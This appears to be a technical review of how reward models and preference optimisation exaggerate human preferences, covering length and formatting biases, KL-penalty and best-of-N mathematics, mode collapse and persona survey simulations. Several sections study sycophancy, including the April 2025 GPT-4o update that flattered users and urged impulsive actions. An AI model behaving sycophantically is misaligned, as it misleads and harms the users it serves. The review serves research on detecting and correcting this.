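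Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because a feature is more salient to people when it is the only difference between the two answers they are comparing than it would be in ordinary data. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) similarly state, but do not test, that side-by-side comparison makes differences in style more salient. Jargon in natural answers may also accompany real expertise, whereas jargon that a rewriter adds to a finished answer only makes it harder to read.

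The same distinction helps reconcile two findings about length. For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length with double rewriting than with a simple comparison of long and short answers, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. A skew of 60.1% is indeed modest. The gap in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test is large mostly because people disliked the padded versions.

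Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the pairs directly, differed from the reward models. They favoured the more agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people favoured it in about 50%. Findings about reward models may therefore not apply to language models that act as judges, and vice versa. GPT-4o had written all the answers it judged.

### How far to trust the pairs

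With 100 pairs per feature, the 26-point gap for length has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, treating the two rates as independent. Using four reward models doesn't narrow the interval much, because all four scored the same pairs. The similar rates for sycophancy are compatible with a moderate difference in either direction.

The human majorities are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, after leaving out ties and three-way splits. The rate for length was 71.9%, which implies that only about 16% of the remaining votes were unanimous. The implied share for sycophancy was about 22%. Three people choosing at random between two options would be unanimous 25% of the time. A second panel of three would probably have disagreed with the first on many of these pairs, so zero miscalibration is not a realistic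 standard. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the voters there were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise in language technology.

GPT-4o's rewrites can also change features other than the intended one. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer has a series of short headings and the specific answer is continuous prose, so the reward model may have responded to the headings. Rewriting twice can't fix this, because the headings appear when GPT-4o makes an answer vaguer and disappear when it makes the answer more specific. For the second rewrite for structure, the appendix mistakenly repeats the instruction for removing agreement, so readers can't check how GPT-4o produced the plain versions.

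*DynaCF* (2026) describes a later measure that captures the size of an effect, which skew ignores. It starts from the answer raters chose, neutralises its formatting, length or tone, and records how much its lead over the rejected answer changes and whether the lead reverses. Because the measure takes the absolute value of the change, it can't distinguish too much weight from too little. It also assigns zero sensitivity to any pair without a valid rewrite.

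*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for features without listing them in advance. For each reward model, the method takes 50 pairs and generates possible explanations for the scores. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with people on that pair and changing the feature in both directions confirms its effect. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't show how often a reward model weights features correctly, because it keeps only disagreements. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that controls for style, provides broader evidence of a problem. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on RM-Bench's hard setting.

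### Correcting the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They selected pairs from Skywork in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some ordinary examples for structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

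| Feature | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

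All changes are in percentage points. Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did, the estimates moved slightly in the wrong direction. This is expected, because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the extra pairs, which teaches the reward model to penalise it whether or not people dislike it. Developers should therefore measure the human rate first and leave out features on which the reward model already roughly matches it.

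Training can reduce several skews in a single reward model at once. Training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the skew from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. The model's score on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer, fell by about 0.9%.

Srivastava and colleagues use ties to train a reward model to ignore spurious features rather than penalize them, without having to list those features beforehand. Their method, Crome, first uses a language model to identify the properties that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then creates versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of those properties, and labels the better version as the winner. For the ties, it attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither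 answer addresses the new question, so their remaining differences, including length and formatting, should not matter, and training pushes the predicted probability that either one wins towards 50%.

Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These results show better choices overall, but they don't measure whether the reward model now weights any particular feature as people do. The method also relies on a language model to pick which features should matter. If people find lists easier to read, as the votes on structured answers suggest, training the reward model to ignore formatting entirely would make it match their preferences less closely.

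Another approach tries to separate spurious from non-spurious properties inside the reward model. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, treat each text as the product of hidden variables of both kinds. They prove that, under their assumptions about how the data arise, the non-spurious variables can be recovered even without a proxy for the spurious ones. They then train the reward model on the recovered variables and report less reliance on spurious correlations in both synthetic and real data. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, which are hard to check for human preferences.

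Sometimes a reward model learns its target correctly, but developers object to the target. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and many of the winning answers contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the raters' choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions, where chance is 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The original model had not exaggerated what these raters wanted, so the improvement came from replacing their judgment with the developers'.

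## How optimising for a learned reward enlarges a small preference

A reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still lead to an assistant that overuses lists. Preference optimisation uses comparisons between answers to change how often the model writes lists. The resulting rate depends on how much raters like lists, how often the model used them beforehand, and how strong the optimisation is.

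### The policy that optimisation aims for

Developers usually reward the model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the base policy, which is the policy it had before this stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

where β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes the penalty smaller and lets the policy move further. (Some papers use the same letter for the inverse.)

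Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer has a bulleted list. The base policy puts lists in a share p of its answers, the new policy puts them in a share q, and a list adds g points to the score. The quantity to maximise is then

q × g − (1/β) × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × e^(βg)

Optimisation therefore multiplies the odds of a list by e^(βg). The same argument for any set of possible responses y gives the general formula:

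optimal probability of y = base probability of y × e^(β × reward of y) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Skobelev and colleagues note that direct preference optimisation also fits a policy of this form.

If raters prefer the answer with a list in 65% of pairs, a perfectly calibrated reward model adds 0.62 points for a list. The table shows how the rate of lists changes for several base policies. The last column is for a different procedure, which draws four answers from the base policy and keeps the highest-scoring one.

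| Base rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 6% | 18% | 4% |
| 30% | 44% | 73% | 90% | 76% |
| 50% | 65% | 86% | 96% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.95% | nearly 100% |

With a base rate of 30%, the same raters and the same reward lead the assistant to use lists in 44% of answers at a β of 1 and in 90% at a β of 5. Under the proportional norm, which is 65%, the first rate is too low and the second too high. The assistant would match the raters at a β of about 2.4, but nothing in the training procedure selects that value. Under the majority norm, both rates are too low.

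Optimisation changes a feature's rate little if the base policy almost always or almost never produces it. At a β of 1, a base rate of 30% rises by 14 points, while rates of 1% and 99% rise by less than one point. Strong optimisation can still make a rare feature much more common. At a β of 5, a stock phrase that the base policy used in 1% of answers would appear in 18%, even if raters preferred it only 65% of the time.

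The formula describes the policy that training would reach if the network could represent any policy and the optimisation ran to completion. Shapira and colleagues point out that common algorithms only approximate this result, and real training runs may stop well before reaching it.

### Taking the best of several samples

Choosing the best of N samples applies the reward model without further training. In the example, the chosen answer lacks a list only if all four drafts lack one, which happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The size of the raters' preference doesn't affect this result. If they preferred lists in only 51% of pairs, the best of four would still have a list 76% of the time, whereas optimisation at a β of 5 would raise the rate only to 34%.

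The example is extreme because nothing except the list affects the score. Suppose the score also varies for unrelated reasons, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. With a 65% preference for lists, the best of four then has a list about 44% of the time. The β columns of the table would stay the same, because variation unrelated to lists cancels out of the formula for the optimal policy.

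Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for best-of-N sampling. If U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, choosing the best of N changes the rate of a feature by

N × covariance(feature, U^(N−1))

where the feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. With four samples, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes 3.4 times as likely as before, and one at the median becomes half as likely. A feature therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. Unlike the formula for the optimal policy, this result is exact, provided there are no ties.

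### When a feature grows and when it shrinks

Shapira and colleagues are mainly interested in sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. Their analysis applies to any feature, though. For optimisation with a KL penalty, the change in the feature's rate is

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base rate, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average over those without it. For lists at a β of 1, m₁ is 1.86, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.26, which gives the rise of 14 points. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.21 at a base rate of 30% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

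The feature becomes less common whenever m₁ is smaller than m₀. If raters preferred lists in only 35% of pairs, a base rate of 30% would fall to 19% at a β of 1 and to 2% at a β of 5. Preference optimisation therefore exaggerates dislikes as well as likes, so even a conspicuous feature becomes less common if raters dislike it.

When β is small, the feature becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. When β is large, the averages are not a reliable guide because the highest scores dominate m₁ and m₀. Suppose half the base policy's answers agree with the user's mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the mistake, and of these, 90% score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 3. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.3 for correction, so agreement rises from 50% to 55% at a β of 0.5. At a β of 2, the excellent corrections dominate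 and agreement falls to 15%. The same reversal happens in best-of-N sampling, where agreement rises to 77% with four samples but falls to 19% with 32.

### From raters' bias to the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace a mean gap that favours agreement to raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. For each pair, they take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean gap in the learned reward.

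Agreement can win most comparisons even when its average log odds of winning are negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average log odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimisation would reduce agreement. If no set of scores fits the preferences, the learned scores can also favour the opposite side from the average log odds. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the raters' average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, while the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

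Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would reduce sycophancy, but they haven't tested this.

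### Testing the prediction on users' mistakes

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them all with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

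Correction had the higher average reward score on most prompts, but agreement did on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Shapira and colleagues next divided the prompts by the direction of this gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of the change, especially since the answers used to measure the gap came from a different model. The researchers also compared a fine-tuned model with a preference-optimised version, which was more sycophantic. That comparison is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because it doesn't vary the reward while holding the rest of the training fixed.

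The reward models may have responded to style as well as agreement. One set of instructions told the language model to support the user and the other to put accuracy first, so the answers probably differed in warmth and confidence too. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. The 30–40% is therefore an estimate for these two kinds of answer, and the share for agreement alone could be higher or lower.

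### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also prefer an answer simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse in chat assistants. They connect it to established findings in cognitive psychology and report it in preference datasets. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, raters tended to choose the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct. But likely text may also be clearer or more fluent, so this correlation does not prove that familiarity is the cause.

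The formula for the optimal policy shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus α times the natural log of its base probability. Substituting this into the formula gives

optimal probability of y ∝ (base probability of y)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × quality of y)

For answers of equal quality, the bias raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + αβ. Suppose three equally good answers have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.5 and β is 2, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If β is 5 instead, the exponent is 3.5 and they become 83%, 14% and 3%. An exponent of 2 has the same effect on these answers as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, but here the distortion is part of the policy rather than a sampling setting.

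Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt and needs no further training. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. On Jang and colleagues' 100 survey questions, this technique did about as well as their method of asking for the distribution directly.

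Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from requesting several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request achieved 92.8% coverage with GPT-4o and 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 77.6% and 89.3% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. These tests measured how many different answers the models could find, not whether the stated probabilities were accurate.

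### Why a KL penalty does not preserve variety

The KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the base policy, but it doesn't always protect variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings the optimal policy is concentrated on few answers even with the penalty, so better optimisation makes the loss of variety worse.

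The formula for the optimal policy shows two ways a model can end up strongly favouring one answer. If two answers are equally likely under the base policy but one scores a point higher, the odds between them become e^β to 1, or 148 to 1 when β is 5. If two answers have equal rewards, their odds stay the same as under the base policy, whatever the value of β. A correct answer that starts out 99 times as common as another correct answer stays that way, because neither the reward nor the KL penalty favours a more even split. GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not solve the problem.

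*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but under a weaker definition. The proof shows only that every answer with some probability under the base policy keeps some probability under the optimal one. An answer with a probability of one in a million satisfies that condition, although users would probably never see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different objective that spreads probability evenly over all high-reward answers. They report that it improves variety and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. Both methods suit a search for many good solutions. Imitation, however,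 should match the target's proportions, so an even split between answers that people choose 70% and 30% of the time is also a distortion.

Both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation can reduce variety. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model that its developers say was trained with supervised fine-tuning and without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference optimisation reduced variety in summaries but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction following.

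### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

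*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI also said it uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. This fits the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe. If people are slightly more likely to approve of answers that support them, a reward based on their approval favours those answers, and optimisation can make them much more common.

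The episode shows that a developer can release an assistant with this fault, and that the developer blamed its feedback signal, but it doesn't show that optimisation exaggerated what users wanted. Users may have preferred the supportive answers when they rated them, in which case the model may have reproduced a short-term preference that OpenAI should not have chosen as its target. An update can also change more than the reward. OpenAI's description of its process, which Willison (2025) quotes, begins with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses, and those examples affect the assistant's manner too. Separating these causes would require comparing agreement rates on the same prompts between versions that differ only in the feedback signal or only in the optimisation strength.

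### Weaker optimisation and targeted penalties

Lowering β is the simplest correction, but it weakens everything the reward encourages. Suppose the base policy is accurate half the time, raters prefer the accurate answer in 90% of pairs, and accuracy is unrelated to lists. Reducing β from 5 to 1 then lowers the rate of lists from 90% to 44%, but it also lowers accuracy from more than 99.9% to 90%. Stopping training early has a similar drawback.

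Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

This is just enough to stop optimisation from making agreement more common than under the base policy. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary optimisation would have produced. The relative probabilities among agreeing answers stay the same, as do those among correcting answers, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing well.

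The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to identify which beliefs are false. Without the second, training would discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right. Optimisation may also exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by favouring answers that endorse a false belief through selective framing instead of open agreement. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single value, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. They did not test the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

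A penalty of this kind returns the feature to the base policy's rate, which may not be the right one. If lists should appear in 40% of answers and the base rate is 30%, the penalty at a β of 5 should be 0.53 points instead of the full 0.62. Under strong optimisation, small errors in the penalty also change the rate a lot. A penalty that is 0.1 points too low gives a rate of 52% instead of 40%. Developers therefore need to measure the rate in finished answers and adjust the penalty.

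The same method can control length by subtracting a fixed amount for each token. Counting tokens is easy and doesn't require a detector that the model could exploit, but longer answers often contain useful detail, and a uniform penalty would remove some of it along with the padding. It would also shorten answers to questions that need a long explanation. Setting a separate penalty for each kind of question would reduce this problem, provided developers know how long good answers to each kind should be.

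### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, instead change the objective so that the policy reproduces the proportions in the reward model's preferences. They note that a policy trained with the ordinary objective inherits the base policy's imbalances even when the reward is perfect. If raters prefer lists 65% of the time and β is 1, the trained policy uses lists in 65% of its answers only when the base policy used them in 50%. When the base policy used them in 1%, the trained policy uses them in just 1.8%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority's preferences, "preference collapse".

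Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety:

average of [reward of y − ln π(y)]

The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to e^reward. If raters choose one of two responses 65% of the time, the policy also chooses it over the other 65% of the time, whatever the base policy did. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, no other penalty that depends only on the response's probability has this property. They intend the penalty only for questions without a single correct answer. On a factual question, matching raters who choose the right answer 90% of the time would mean giving the wrong answer 10% of the time.

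The method can produce nonsense when applied directly to text, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and the reward model may not score them all low enough. For a small model, OPT-1.3B, perplexity (generally lower for better text) was about 2,344 with the new objective and about 7 with ordinary optimisation. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the new term only for responses that the base policy makes probable enough, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

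They then sampled pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities for each pair and the reward model's preferences. With this modified version, the average divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The remaining gap is large. A language model would have a divergence of 1.57 if it gave 100% probability to one response in a pair and the reward model gave that response only 21%.

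The correction also increased the average length of Llama-2-7B's responses from 108 to 254 and raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. A stricter setting, which applied the new term to fewer responses, produced an average length of 227 and a divergence of 1.62.

The extra length may come from matching the proportions of exact wordings rather than of the choices people care about. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, raters like tea and coffee equally, and the model knows ten ways to suggest tea but only one way to suggest coffee. If all eleven responses have the same reward, matching gives each the same probability, so the model suggests tea 91% of the time. Long answers may be favoured in the same way, because there are far more possible long answers than short ones. To reproduce raters' preferences between tea and coffee, or between lists and paragraphs, developers would have to group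 responses by that feature and match the proportions of the groups.

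## Language models that imitate people and groups

A language model can also imitate someone without further training. Researchers describe a person in the prompt, such as a married 45-year-old man who has a degree, votes Republican and follows politics closely, and ask the model to answer as that person would. They might ask how warmly he feels towards the Democratic Party on a scale from 0 to 100. These descriptions are called personas, and they are often built from the records of real survey respondents. Researchers use hundreds or thousands of them to try out questionnaires or simulate social networks.

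### What the model draws on

Behaviour cloning adjusts a network until its probabilities match the target's recorded behaviour, whereas persona prompting doesn't compare the model's output with recorded behaviour. A model prompted to imitate a group relies on what it learned from text by the group's members and from other people's text about them, which can include exaggerated beliefs about the group.

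Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans average 60 on a scale of conservatism, and other people imagine that Republicans average 75. A model that gives equal weight to Republicans' own writing and to other people's accounts of them will produce an average of 67.5 for Republicans. With Democrats as the baseline, the exaggeration ratio is 1.25, even though the model has reproduced its training text faithfully. A group's own writing may also be unrepresentative, because people who post about politics probably hold stronger views than people who don't.

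*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) calls an imitation "deep" if the model answers as a member of the group would, and "shallow" if it answers as outsiders believe a member would. It cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that models prompted with demographic labels tended to answer like outsiders. Many survey questions can't distinguish the two, because outsiders correctly predict how members would answer. Kang and colleagues therefore chose questions about how American partisans see each other, on which earlier surveys had found large misperceptions.

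### A caricature test without human data

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as an imitation that exaggerates what distinguishes its subject and so makes the subject easier to identify. Their test works as follows for a nonbinary person commenting on computers in an online forum:

1. The model writes 100 comments on computers by "a person". This is the default persona.
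2. It writes 100 comments by a nonbinary person, with no topic given. This is the default topic.
3. It writes 100 comments on computers by a nonbinary person. This is the simulation under test.
4. To measure individuation, the researchers train a classifier on 80% of the comments from steps 1 and 3 and check how often it identifies the source of the rest. If its accuracy is close to 50%, the persona made no detectable difference and the simulation can't be a caricature.
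5. To measure exaggeration, they find the words that distinguish the comments in step 1 from those in step 2. The numerical representations of these words in context define a "semantic axis" with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. The researchers then measure how closely each set of comments aligns with the persona end.

The final score is

(simulation − default persona) / (default topic − default persona)

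If the average alignments are −0.10 for the default persona, 0.30 for the default topic and 0.14 for the simulation, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the comments focus on computers as much as an unspecified person's would, and a score of 1 means they focus on identity as much as they would if nobody had mentioned computers.

Cheng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4 in 2023, with 15 personas and 30 pairs of general and specific topics in the forum setting. The classifier distinguished every persona from the default more often than chance. Exaggeration scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. General topics such as health produced higher scores than specific ones, so the researchers recommend asking about specific topics.

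The score compares the model only with its own defaults, so it doesn't measure exaggeration relative to real people. It would be the same whether real nonbinary people mention their identity often or hardly ever when they discuss computers. Stereotyped simulations can also score low. GPT-4's simulated women did, even though, with no topic given, they wrote about things like how pleased they were with a new vacuum cleaner.

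### Simulated voters and real ones

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo imitate 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For each respondent, the model generated 30 sets of ratings from 0 to 100 for political parties and other social groups. Across all respondents, the average ratings were close to the human ones, but within each party some were 10 to 20 points too extreme. Simulated Democrats, for example, rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did.

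The personas overstated the party divide slightly but understated the variety of opinion by about half. Bisbee and colleagues' figures imply that real partisans rated their own party about 55 points above the other one, and simulated partisans about 60 points. Against a baseline of no gap, that is an exaggeration ratio of 1.09. But the standard deviation of the gap was 31.4 points for people and 16.1 for personas, so the simulated gap is 2.1 times the real one when measured in standard deviations. A researcher who used the personas to plan a survey on whether polarisation had risen since 2012 would conclude that 33 respondents were enough, but the real data show that almost ten times as many are needed.

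In an early version of the analysis, the personas exaggerated the divide by a factor of about 6.5. Bisbee and colleagues dropped this result from the main article after the same prompt produced less extreme answers a few months later, according to the *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. Such ratios are also unreliable for respondents who feel almost equally warm towards both sides.

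The personas exaggerated some associations but not others. Party affiliation predicted the simulated ratings more strongly than the real ones, while ideology predicted both about equally well. Overall, 48% of the estimated associations between respondents' characteristics and their ratings differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. Party is highly distinctive in political surveys, so its stronger association with the simulated ratings fits the idea that imitation overstates what sets groups apart, but the reversed signs are a different kind of error.

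In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) found a larger excess with more detailed personas. These personas included the respondent's party, vote, ideology and interests, along with lists of groups the respondent "loves" or "hates". They overstated the gap between feelings towards the two parties by 15 points compared with the ANES answers. The lists alone could cause much of this excess. The researchers put a group on the "love" list if the respondent had rated it 90 or above, and on the "hate" list if the rating was 10 or below. Someone who rated the two parties 90 and 10 has a gap of 80 points, but a model could reasonably turn "love" and "hate" into ratings of 100 and 0.

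*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) has the widest comparison, using two open models and one commercial model to simulate respondents to three American surveys. The surveys are one labelled CEK in the paper (622 respondents, 14 questions on subjects such as climate and taxes), the 2024 General Social Survey (856 respondents, 12 questions) and a survey on federal spending (1,284 respondents, 5 questions). Each persona included only age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the simulated result divided by the human one.

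| Model and survey | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Correlation between unrelated issues | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, CEK | 1.84 | 0.91 | 1.73 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.36 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 1.58 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, CEK | 1.76 | 0.56 | 2.80 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.23 | 3.21 |
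| Gemma-4-26B, spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 2.04 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, CEK | 2.23 | 0.41 | 4.65 | 7.56 |

In every row, the parties are too far apart and their members are too alike. Sampling error can't explain this, because two samples of real people differed by at most 9% in the gap between parties and 4% in the spread within them.

The two distortions compound, making party seem to matter more than it does. Suppose party explains 10% of the variation among real people. Widening the gap by a factor of 1.84 and shrinking the spread to 0.91 times its real value raises that share to 31%. With GPT-6.1-Sol's figures, it rises to 77%. These increases, by factors of 3.1 and 7.7, are close to what Bang and colleagues measured.

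Real people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, are only loosely connected, especially among people who pay little attention to politics. The simulated respondents, however, answered like committed ideologues. GPT-6.1-Sol had the largest errors, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent. The comparison doesn't show, then, that more capable models imitate people less accurately.

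A text can also shift personas' answers more than it shifts real people's. In the spending survey, some respondents first saw a news-style text about a subject such as crime or health care. The texts shifted real people's views on the relevant spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's personas. The pattern of effects across subjects was similar (a correlation of 0.85), so the personas reproduced the human tendency but exaggerated it about sixfold.

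### Errors in different directions

A study of simulated friendships found no common direction of error. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) built 100 personas from ANES respondents and had five models choose each persona's friends from among the others. They varied the prompt and repeated the procedure to produce 1,000 networks. They compared the shares of Democratic and Republican friends in these networks with the respondents' answers about how many of their friends or family belonged to each party, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

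Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B exaggerated the separation between parties, giving personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Llama-3.1 70B's errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B mainly gave all personas too few Republican friends, so they understated simulated Republicans' tendency to have friends in their own party.

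The benchmark is imperfect because it includes family, whom people don't choose, and because real friendships depend on who lives or works nearby. Tonin and colleagues also had to convert percentages into verbal categories, so a persona with up to 20% Democratic friends counted as having none. These problems make the size of the errors uncertain, but they affect all five models, so they can't easily explain why the errors differ in direction.

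Kang and colleagues found that the direction can vary even within one model. They asked personas to rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, and measured the "hostility gap", the difference between how a party's supporters and its opponents rate it. They also measured the "meta-perception gap", or how far people exaggerate the other side's opinions. The table gives results for Republican personas, in points on each survey's scale.

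| Respondents | Hostility gap | Meta-perception gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.61 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, list of characteristics | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, long life story | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2-72B, list of characteristics | 0.19 | 4.45 |
| Qwen2-72B, long life story | 0.94 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o, agent with expert summaries | 1.49 | 0.41 |

Given a plain list of characteristics, Qwen2-72B showed about an eighth of the real hostility and nearly four times the real misperception. Llama-3.1 70B got the direction of the misperception wrong. Both are base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. That may be why they showed so little hostility, but the study did not compare the same model before and after such training.

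The GPT-4o agent's hostility gap was slightly smaller than the real one. But its answers varied so little that the gap was 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for people. The agent therefore appears to exaggerate partisan hostility only when the gap is standardised.

### One person's writing style

Imitating an individual's writing differs from imitating a group's because the model has to capture one person's habits, not just an average. Much of the concern in this area is that models write too generically. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) treats style as a person's individual language habits and warns that help from a model could push writers towards a more uniform style. That would understate what makes each writer distinctive.

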